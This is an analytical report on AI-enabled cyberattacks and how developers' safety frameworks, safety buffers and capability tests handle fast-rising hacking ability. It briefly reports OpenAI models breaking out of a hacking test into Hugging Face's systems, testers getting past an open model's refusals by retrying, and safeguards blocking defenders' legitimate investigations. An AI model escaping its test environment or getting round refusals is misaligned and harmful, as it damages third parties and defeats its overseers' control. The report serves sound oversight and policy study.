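On 24 November, a week before AISI published its results, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC described agentic offensive frameworks, software that lets AI agents run hacking tools, plan an attack and adapt to the results. Developers had built many of these frameworks for authorised testing, but attackers combine them with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers.

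The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that the tools gave them no capability a typical attacker lacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the agents looked for easy targets such as default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems. The tools made these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Of the four factors, the number of attempts has risen, and this did not require a model that could solve Zero Energy.

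In an earlier assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI tools would enable more states and other groups to break into systems. The agency correctly predicted an increase but gave no number, so we can't tell from the assessment whether the increase came sooner than it expected.

It is harder to say how large the problem has become. The security company Infrawatch found the frameworks on 8,105 internet hosts, but this is a count of installations rather than attacks, and some may belong to legitimate testers. Reported attacks may also have risen partly because organisations have learned to recognise them.

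ITPro reports that the NCSC counted 80 nationally significant incidents in the 12 months to the end of August 2026, down from the 204 that POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, cites from the NCSC's 2025 review. Such incidents made up 24% of cases in the newer count and 48% in the older one, so the NCSC may have changed how it classifies them. The figures are still evidence against a large wave of serious attacks in the months after Mythos Preview appeared, though they end just before the rise that the NCSC reported in November.

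The best-known recent case is also uncertain. On 26 November, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions detected an attack that led it to take services offline. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) reports that the department had found no evidence of stolen personal details and that benefit and pension payments continued. Four days later, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. But IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes that the government has not named the tools or methods, and that its statement is not a completed forensic finding. Until investigators publish more, the attack can't be used as evidence of what criminals can do with the newest models.

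Expert Insights reports that Google disrupted the first known campaign to use a zero-day exploit developed by AI. This one case shows that attackers have begun to use AI for the kind of work that exploit benchmarks measure, but not how often they succeed. Most of the AI use that the NCSC describes is much simpler.

### How long defenders have after a surprise

OpenAI's safeguards prevent most people from using its models as AISI did. Open-weight models lack such safeguards, and users can often undo even the training that makes these models refuse requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

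In its July 2026 study, AISI measured how far open-weight models lag by matching each with an earlier closed model of similar ability and counting the months between their releases. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was itself behind the frontier. The lag of four to seven months therefore applies to the best open-weight model, and others can be further behind.

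Defenders can use this lag as preparation time, but they lose part of it if they learn late what the closed model can do:

time left = lag − time from the closed model's release until defenders learn of its abilities

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, a comparable one would appear between early January and early April 2027. A company that first learned from AISI's announcement on 1 December how well Astra could attack a network would have one to four months before then. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the same lag would put a comparable open-weight model between mid-March and mid-June. But defenders can't plan around these later dates, because GPT-6 Astra also solved Zero Energy.

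These dates are rough. AISI warned that it can't predict from its study whether open-weight models will match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. If those jumps depended on methods that other developers don't know, the lag could grow. The true lag could also be shorter than AISI measured, since it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models. Kimi K3, whose developer planned to release it openly at the end of July, finished The Last Ones in one of NIST's ten attempts. That was less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the range, though one success is too few to show that the two models are equally good.

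Attackers who get around a closed model's safeguards can use its abilities without waiting for the lag to pass. Others will need extra time to adapt an open model to their work. According to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, Russian hackers already retrain open models for intelligence work instead of building their own.

Running costs will deter few attackers. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run on its cyber ranges at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the cost of one with Opus, so even a model that rarely succeeds could be worth using against many weak networks.

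## How safeguards can be planned when forecasts may be wrong

The developer of a strong closed model can give defenders more time by holding the model back or by releasing it with most of its hacking abilities blocked. The developer has to choose before it knows exactly what the model can do, and it needs time to build the safeguards. Many AI developers have published their rules for such decisions, called safety frameworks.

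### How a safety framework works

The process in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has four main steps:

1. **Threshold.** OpenAI describes an ability that could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
2. **Test.** Automated tests come first. For each one, OpenAI chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached the threshold. Experts can then investigate further.
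3. **Decision.** A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process.
4. **Safeguard.** OpenAI adds protections and judges whether they reduce the risk enough.

OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best scaffolds available, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, work on the safeguards starts before the formal decision.

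Google DeepMind has a similar framework, last revised in April 2026. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the cybersecurity thresholds of several developers. The Google DeepMind wording below is from the previous version of the framework, which the paper used.

| Developer and level | What the model can do | What the developer has to do |
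|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Secure the model during development, and add safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Have safeguards in place during development, and halt development until it has specified the standards for them |
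| Google DeepMind, Cyber Uplift Level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Reduce the risk to an acceptable level before external release, and protect the model from theft |

By contrast, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for hacking. Anthropic does restrict its models' hacking abilities, but outsiders can't learn from these thresholds how skilled a model has to be before the restrictions apply.

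The frameworks changed little in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI said in August that it would revise its framework, but it was still using the Critical level in November. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a change in October that concerned tests of biological safeguards.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also has alert thresholds, which warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind estimates how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually includes safeguards, but if the model is still far from the critical level, Google DeepMind may just move the alert threshold. The distance between the alert threshold and the critical level is called a safety buffer. If faster progress makes the buffer too small, Google DeepMind may test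 more often or move the threshold, but the framework doesn't say how large the buffer should be.

### Acting on proof or on doubt

A test often leaves it unclear whether a model has reached a threshold. A developer can choose to act either when the test shows that the model has reached the threshold or when the test can no longer rule that out.

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can break into more than half of all systems of a certain type. The developer tests the model on a random sample of them and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate. Under the first rule, the developer acts when the whole interval is above 50%, and under the second, as soon as the interval includes 50%.

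| Systems in the sample | Successes needed to act on doubt | Successes needed to act on proof |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 100 | 40 | 61 |

With ten systems, the rules give different results for two to eight successes. With a hundred, their results differ only between 40 and 60 successes, so the choice of rule matters less in larger tests.

A developer that waits for proof that a model is dangerous risks letting staff or customers use it without the necessary safeguards. If the developer adds safeguards before it has proof and the model turns out to be harmless, it will have delayed a release, blocked legitimate work and paid for protection before it was needed. That protection can be expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

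The better rule depends on how these costs compare. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, a developer should act when

p × cost of missing a dangerous model > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If missing a dangerous model does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability that the model is dangerous is above 10%. Nobody knows precisely how much harm either mistake would do in the case of hacking, but the harm that defines OpenAI's thresholds is so large that it is reasonable to act on a fairly small chance.

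If a developer adds safeguards only after tests prove a capability, it can delay them by testing badly, because weak tests rarely prove anything. Requiring safeguards until tests rule the capability out gives the developer a reason to build harder tests, since a saturated test can't rule out a higher level. But nobody can rule out a capability with complete certainty, so this second rule needs a stated probability. OpenAI has not published one for its "cannot rule out" decisions.

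### How OpenAI handled Astra

OpenAI has used the more cautious rule for cybersecurity since at least February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex and, as a precaution, treated the model as High. It took a similar approach to biology in June 2025, when it prepared stronger safeguards as its models approached the High level.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* notes that OpenAI had not yet classified the model, but the company added safeguards without waiting to do so. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it isolated its test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its parameters. It also paused any internal work with Astra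 that did not yet meet the new requirements.

For two weeks, OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI links this pause to an incident in July, so it was not simply a result of the Critical assessment. In that incident, OpenAI models other than Astra broke out of a hacking test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

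On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, based on automated tests and work by experts. In one of the experts' tests, Astra combined flaws in a hardened browser into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

OpenAI started the stricter controls while it was still unsure whether Astra was Critical, 25 days before it concluded in September that the model was. By its own standard, then, the precaution was not a false alarm. Nobody can tell whether it prevented any harm, but if OpenAI had waited for the September decision, work on the model would have continued under weaker rules for those 25 days.

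OpenAI's preparations were less complete than it had anticipated in its framework. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, when it already had Astra, it was still planning the update. OpenAI described the new safeguards in its August and September posts and concluded that they were sufficient. These descriptions may satisfy the requirement to specify standards, but OpenAI was writing the standards while under pressure to release the model they applied to.

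At release, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It also trained the model to refuse more harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to get around the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, an attacker who made five independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would get past the refusals at least once 36% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure would be 93%. OpenAI therefore also uses filters outside the model and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

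The restrictions continued with later models. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that in November OpenAI gave a specialised hacking model only to selected customers at first and planned to widen access in the following weeks.

### How large a safety buffer needs to be

Acting on doubt helps when a developer is uncertain about an existing model. The developer also has to allow for models improving while it is still building safeguards, which is the purpose of a buffer.

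In the worst case, a model passes the alert level just after a test. The developer doesn't notice until the next test and then needs more time to install safeguards. Let L be the time between tests plus the time to install the safeguards, and D the doubling time of the time horizon, both in months. Before the protection is in place, the horizon grows by a factor of

2^(L/D)

If X is the dangerous horizon, the alert level therefore has to be no higher than X/2^(L/D).

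Suppose a developer considers a 16-hour horizon dangerous, tests every two months and needs four months to install safeguards, so L is six months. The last column of the table shows what happens if the developer sets its alert level for a doubling time of eight months but progress is faster.

| Actual doubling time | Growth in six months | Highest alert level that leaves enough time | Time without safeguards if the alert is at 9.5 hours |
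|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7-fold | 9.5 hours | None |
| 4.7 months | 2.4-fold | 6.6 hours | 2.5 months |
| 3 months | 4-fold | 4 hours | 3.8 months |

With a doubling time of three months, the horizon rises from 9.5 to 16 hours in a little over two months, but the safeguards still take six months to prepare. In general, the time without safeguards is L × (1 − new D/old D), where L is the time needed to prepare them and D is the doubling time. To keep its old alert level, the developer would have to cut L from six months to two and a quarter.

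When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a developer relying on AISI's published eight-month estimate would have had too small a buffer even for the 4.7-month trend. Developers can avoid some of this problem by basing the buffer on the fastest plausible trend instead of the best estimate.

Even the four-fold buffer would not always be large enough. Models improve in steps, so one model may be below the alert level and the next above the dangerous level. A developer that tests the new model before release can still hold it back, but the developer's own staff may already be using it.

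The token budget also matters, because a larger one raised AISI's horizon for the best models seven-fold. If a developer tests with the small budget and attackers use the large one, even a four-fold buffer would be too small before any new model appears. The developer would have to multiply its buffer by seven or, more sensibly, test with as many tokens as an attacker could pay for.

The formula also treats a time horizon as a measure of danger, but it is only a rough one. Doubling the horizon does not mean twice as much damage, because damage depends on more than skill. A single new skill, such as finding a route through a network when nobody has planted one, might increase the danger much more than the horizon indicates. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing trends than for setting an exact alert level.

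### Preparing before the test result

A developer can prepare some safeguards before it knows what the next model can do. This shortens L, so it needs a smaller buffer.

Protecting the model's parameters is useful whatever the test results. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and without waiting for an equally capable open-weight model. OpenAI's framework requires this kind of security during development once a model reaches High. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each critical level, but it can accept weaker protection that matches what other developers use for similar models, so one careless developer could lower the standard for others.

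**Staged access** lets a developer offer the same model with different restrictions to different users. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its generally available models block most cybersecurity work, while verified professionals can apply for fewer restrictions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three levels:

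- Defense Access covers work such as investigating incidents and analysing malware.
- Red Team Access adds penetration testing of systems that the user has permission to test.
- Specialized Access is for a few organisations that test systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government.

Anthropic tested how much the levels change what a user can get from Claude Opus 5.5. The model made five attempts at each of ten multi-stage hacking challenges:

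| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| No special access | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The results show that the restrictions can block most of a model's offensive ability without changing the model. Because the challenges were simulated attacks, the results don't measure how often the restrictions block defensive work or how well they resist attempts to get around them.

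Staged access also reduces the harm from restricting a model when its risks are uncertain. If a developer can quickly give verified defenders access, a false alarm delays fewer of the people who would benefit from the model.

**Early access** gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers can use a similar model. Anthropic did this with Project Glasswing, which it merged into the three-level programme in October. Help Net Security reports that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak. Its Blue level is for defensive work, and its Red level also covers penetration testing and exploit development.

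But finding flaws protects no one until somebody fixes them. Aspen Digital, a US technology policy organisation, reports that in a separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, Anthropic had confirmed 1,587 serious vulnerabilities by 22 May and told the maintainers about an estimated 530. The maintainers had patched 75 of those, or about 14%. The share was low partly because the search had started only weeks earlier, but several maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

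The time for repairs is also getting shorter. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90. Anthropic is shortening the deadline because another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw, so secrecy protects users for less time.

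The buffer formula gives a similar figure. If 90 days was right for a doubling time of eight months, the equivalent for a doubling time of three months is 90 × 3/8, or about 34 days. The match is a coincidence, because Anthropic did not calculate its deadline this way, but both figures are based on the assumption that a fixed delay offers less protection when models improve faster.

The new deadlines give organisations less time to install patches, because Anthropic will publish the full technical details of a flaw 30 days after a patch exists instead of 45. Aspen Digital gives a median of 43 days for fully resolving flaws on a US government list of vulnerabilities that attackers already exploit. If organisations take as long with the flaws that Anthropic reports, about half will have fixed them after 45 days, but fewer than half after 30.

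**Agreed conditions for a pause** should specify what triggers it, which work stops and what evidence allows the work to resume. OpenAI's monitoring rules are a small-scale example. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI was less specific about its largest training run. It said it wanted more evidence of safe behaviour and better security before restarting, but it did not publish what test result would be enough. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that the company paused training its strongest models again in late September, after further incidents. The company resumed training in October with better protection and the models cut off from the internet.

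Competition makes it hard for an AI developer to promise a pause. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards were not ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In the current version, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace. It promises to follow some stricter rules only when it is confident its competitors are doing the same.

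OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI must say so publicly, remain more protective than the competitor and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. An unexpectedly capable model at one company can therefore lead to weaker safeguards at another, at a time when defenders have had little time to prepare.

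### Vague thresholds and self-assessment

Jackson and colleagues object that many thresholds are vague and only weakly connected to evidence. OpenAI, for example, does not specify in its definition of Critical how many systems count as "many" or what makes a system "hardened". The meaning of "hardened" mattered for Astra because OpenAI and Irregular may have understood the term differently.

The industry accepts part of this criticism. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that setting thresholds and testing for them can be difficult. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It prefers to require a strong argument that the model is safe. This allows new kinds of evidence but leaves more to the assessor's judgement.

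Thresholds can be more precise. Magic, a small AI developer, includes among its thresholds a case in which a malicious computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing power has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. "Substantial" is vague, but testers can reproduce the time and budget.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes thresholds based on expected damage instead of capability. A developer would first estimate the damage from an attack without AI, then use test scores to estimate how much a model changes each part of that calculation. The developer could then say, for instance, that above a certain score it is 90% confident that yearly damage will exceed $1 billion.

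Jackson and colleagues suggest using Bayesian networks, which connect the probabilities of many events and update them as evidence arrives. With either method, outsiders could see which assumption led to a decision. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm from AI, so a precise figure could be far from the truth. For now, a developer could combine a broad description of the danger with published test scores that trigger action. OpenAI already sets such scores internally but doesn't include them in its published cybersecurity thresholds.

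Another objection is that developers assess themselves. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the company's latest framework, criticises it for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says that OpenAI does not state how sure it has to be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

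Developers can reply that outsiders test their models, and that OpenAI gave Astra a more severe rating than Irregular's results alone would have supported. But one strict rating is weak evidence of how a company will decide when a competitor is about to overtake it. A developer that sells security tools may also benefit from a reputation for powerful models.

Laws are beginning to add some external pressure. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers have to justify the safety of their models and whether their arguments are good enough. Until then, the developer still decides, but outside testers can publish evidence that makes a lenient decision harder to defend.

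### When safeguards get in defenders' way

The incident at Hugging Face shows how restrictions can harm defenders. When the company investigated the attack, the safeguards of commercial models blocked its requests, according to Aspen Digital. The company had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers instead.

OpenAI expected similar problems with Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned the safeguards might stop legitimate tasks, even some unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run by another program through OpenAI's API stops.

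Aspen Digital argues that the US government should help defenders use strong models instead of focusing on restrictions. Attackers can download open-weight models that are only a few months behind closed ones, so restricting closed models may affect defenders more than determined criminals.

This is a good argument against permanent restrictions, but a weaker one against temporary ones. A lag of four to seven months gives defenders time to fix flaws if they have access to the better model during that time. Project Glasswing's results show that selected defenders can do a lot of work while a model remains restricted, but not what organisations outside the programme could have found.

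For many of those organisations, the main problem is how long approval takes. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within a few days, but reviews for Red Team Access may take several weeks, and individual researchers can't apply for that level. A company under attack can't wait even a few days, so it needs to get approved and try the model on realistic investigations before an attack begins. Keeping a capable open-weight model ready on its own computers would also protect it against an unexpected refusal.

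## How often to test, and when to build new tests

The longer a developer waits between tests, the larger its safety buffer has to be. If a dangerous skill appears at a random point between two tests, a developer that tests every three months takes a month and a half on average to detect it, and three months at worst. Testing every six months doubles both delays.

### What can trigger a test

Developers can schedule tests by the calendar or tie them to events:

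| Trigger | When the developer tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar interval | For example, every three months | A jump just after a test |
| Training compute | When the computing power used for training has grown by a set multiple | Gains that need little extra training |
| New checkpoint | When training produces a new saved version | Gains from a better scaffold or a larger token budget |
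| Planned release | Before staff or customers get the model | Skills that appeared earlier in training, and improvements after release |
| Result above forecast | When a score exceeds the predicted range | Everything, if nobody made a forecast |

A sensible schedule combines several of these, with cheap automated tests for every important checkpoint and slower expert work before a release or after a surprising score.

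### The intervals developers have promised

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 2023, committed the company to test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of training. Effective compute is the computing power used for training, adjusted for more efficient training methods. The policy also called for tests every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the second version, quotes the original rule.

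In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the interval to six months of accumulated improvements after training. It said the three-month schedule had pushed its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and over improving their methods. The third version of the policy, from February 2026, is built around Risk Reports, which GovAI says Anthropic has committed to publish every three to six months. A report can rely on older tests, so this schedule keeps the analysis recent but not necessarily the test results.

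OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. The 2025 version sets no compute multiple. It covers frontier models that OpenAI plans to release, major new agents even if only staff use them, and updates that turn out unexpectedly capable. OpenAI also built more automated tests to keep up with more frequent improvements.

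In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In February 2025, it replaced these numbers with a promise to test its most powerful models regularly. It now relies on its alert thresholds.

These compute triggers would have left a model untested for longer if compute grew more slowly. The table is based on the assumptions that effective compute grows tenfold a year and time horizons double every 4.7 months. It leaves out the other triggers in each framework.

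| First framework | Compute trigger | Time between tests | Growth in time horizon meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2-fold | 3.6 months | 1.7-fold |
| Anthropic | 4-fold | 7.2 months | 2.9-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 6-fold | 9.3 months | 4-fold |

Flexible rules let a company test when it has a reason to, and spend longer on each test. But outsiders can't check whether a company tested "regularly", as they could with a three-month deadline. The critique of Anthropic's second version makes a similar objection. Under that version, a full assessment depended on a "routine" preliminary check of whether six months had passed. The critique argues that a plain promise to do a full assessment at least every six months would have been better.

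An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied in a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that the company's tests had significantly understated its models' abilities. The employee added that the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation would probably not have pushed them over. That defence was fair in 2024, but it is much weaker for hacking now that OpenAI has rated a model at the highest level of its own framework.

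### Gains that compute and release triggers miss

Training compute is a convenient guide to when to test because a developer knows it before running any tests. AISI also used it in its first year to help choose which systems to examine. But a model's measured skill can rise a lot while its training compute stays the same, and a rule that calls for new tests only when training compute grows would miss such gains. A better scaffold tripled GPT-4o's score on one set of puzzles, and a larger token budget multiplied one model's time horizon by six.

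Later checkpoints have had more training than earlier ones, but possibly far less than four times as much. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished a cyber range that the older one had failed to finish about a month earlier. A developer that tested only after each fourfold increase in training could easily have missed the difference.

Developers should therefore also retest old models. If somebody publishes a much better scaffold, every model already available may immediately become more capable, and developers won't find this out if they test only the next release.

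Testing only before public release is also too late for the developer's own staff, who may already have used the model for weeks. In August, OpenAI had to pause some internal work with GPT-6 Astra, weeks before its release. OpenAI says it can block internal use of Astra based on an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as intended. A developer could run hacking tests at the same point, before employees connect the model to their code and computers.

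### What European and Californian rules require

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the Code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code's chapter on safety and security covers offensive hacking.

Under the Code, developers divide each serious risk into tiers. They must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and developers must explain their assumptions and uncertainty. They may draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies.

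This comes close to requiring a recorded forecast, but outsiders may not be able to check it. Developers submit their frameworks to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, and publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risk. A forecast tier is also much harder to score than a percentage if the tier is defined with words like "hardened".

The Code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market and lighter tests at trigger points throughout its life. Developers choose these triggers, which can include elapsed time, training compute, wider user access, the computing power a model uses to answer, and new tools. The list covers most of the gains that a trigger based on training compute alone would miss.

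Developers must update their report to the AI Office at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities haven't changed, but they may need new tests to know that. They must update the report sooner if they have reason to believe their earlier case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance after giving the model new tools.

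California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law lets developers decide when to run the tests.

### How long a test lasts

For a test that measures time horizons, a rough estimate of its remaining life is

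life = D × log2(T/H)

where D is the doubling time, T is the length of the longest task and H is the current time horizon. With an 80% horizon of 40 minutes and a longest task of 12 hours, T/H is 18, which leaves 4.2 doublings. The test should last about 33 months if horizons double every eight months, or 20 if they double every 4.7. At the 5.7 months that The Decoder reports from Lyptus Research, it should last about 24, though Lyptus measured 50% horizons.

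| Starting 80% horizon | Doublings until 12 hours | Life at 8 months per doubling | At 4.7 months | At 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 5.5 | 44 months | 26 months | 16 months |
| 40 minutes | 4.2 | 33 months | 20 months | 13 months |
| 4 hours | 1.6 | 13 months | 7 months | 5 months |

A larger token budget can immediately remove much of this time. AISI's estimates of 40 minutes and 4 hours are for the same model, with 2.5 million and 50 million tokens respectively. At 4.7 months per doubling, the larger budget shortens the test's expected life by about a year.

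AISI's own suite lasted much less time than the formula suggests. Starting from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in late September 2025, the formula gives a lifespan of 26 to 44 months on AISI's two trends. AISI reported that some models had already reached the suite's limit by May 2026.

Faster progress explains only part of this. The formula assumes that the test works until the horizon reaches the longest task, but a suite with six long tasks stops giving precise results well before then. In July AISI estimated the best models' horizon at only about two hours with the small budget. If two hours is the practical limit, a horizon of 40 minutes leaves 1.6 doublings, or about seven months at one doubling every 4.7 months. T should therefore be the longest task length at which the suite still has plenty of tasks and the models still fail some of them.

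Adding longer tasks keeps a test useful for only a little longer. At 4.7 months per doubling, extending the longest task from 12 to 24 hours adds just 4.7 months. Adding two years would require tasks 34 times as long as the 12-hour one, or about ten working weeks for an expert. Timing several experts on enough of these tasks would take so long that models might have become too capable for the test before it was ready.

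### When to start building the next one

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. At 4.7 months per doubling, time horizons slightly more than double in that time, so a test that looks twice too hard on the day its builders start is about right on the day they finish. If B is the building time and U is how long the test should stay useful, both in months, its tasks need to be

2^((B + U)/D)

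times as long as the current horizon. This is the arithmetic of the safety buffer applied to tests. For five months of building and a year of use, the factor is about 4 at an eight-month doubling time, 12 at 4.7 months and 51 at three.

By the same reasoning, builders should start on a new test while the existing one has at least five months left. If the best models' horizon doubles every 4.7 months and the existing test has a practical limit of two hours, they should start by the time that horizon reaches 57 minutes. Most of the long tasks may still look well beyond the models' ability at that point.

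AISI started later than that. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports AISI's plan to simulate hardened and defended networks, which came after Mythos Preview had finished one of AISI's two undefended ranges. AISI published the first Zero Energy results on 1 December, almost three months after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. To have the network ready for Astra's launch, AISI would have had to start by early April, when no published result showed any model finishing even the easier range. A public body would find it hard to justify paying for a replacement that early, but if it waits until a model finishes a range, the replacement will be ready too late.

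Building one new test at a time may not be enough. If a test takes five months to build and stays useful for two, an institute needs two or three in development at any moment.

### Keeping some tasks out of reach

A test stays useful longer if it includes tasks that no current model can solve. GPT-6 Astra did not solve 140 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, including all the Elite ones, so a better model could still score much higher. Scores can rise much less on Irregular's smaller Atomic set, where Irregular reports that Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once.

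A task that no model has solved is useful in a test only if it can be solved. Testers can check this by having a human expert complete it first, which is slow, or by giving a model a strong hint and seeing whether it succeeds. Success with the hint would show that the task can be solved, without making the unaided task any easier for the next model.

Testers can also replace the tasks and keep the rest of the test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on the version that OpenAI rebuilt with recent vulnerabilities. The new vulnerabilities may be harder, or Astra may have known some of the old ones, so testers can't plot the two scores on one trend line. Running an older model on both versions at least shows how much harder the new version is.

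A test that every model passes can still rank them by effort, as Zero Energy did with the two Astra models. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on that test used 73.1 million tokens. In the Axios article on outdated tests, David Slater of Armadin also wants the next benchmarks to measure how much effort or money an attack requires. Unlike a pass rate, cost has no 100% ceiling, though it depends partly on what developers charge.

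### Money and experts

Running a finished test is quick and fairly cheap. AISI published its first findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Twelve median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000 in tokens.

The main expense in testing is the people who design the networks, time the tasks and read the transcripts. The Star puts the British government's funding for AISI at £360 million and the 2026 budget of its US counterpart, CAISI, at about $10 million. The British figure may cover several years, so the two may not be comparable, but few countries could afford to build a test like Zero Energy every few months. Institutes can share tests, as AISI and CAISI do, but each additional user makes a leak more likely.

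Specialists also overlook errors. AISI had outside help with Zero Energy and still missed the misconfigured router. Models could do some of the checking, and AISI has already used them to search its research platform for configuration errors.

Axios reports that US agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. Keeping the tasks secret should keep a test useful for longer, but outsiders then can't examine the tasks or judge whether a high score is cause for alarm.

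### When the tests themselves cause harm

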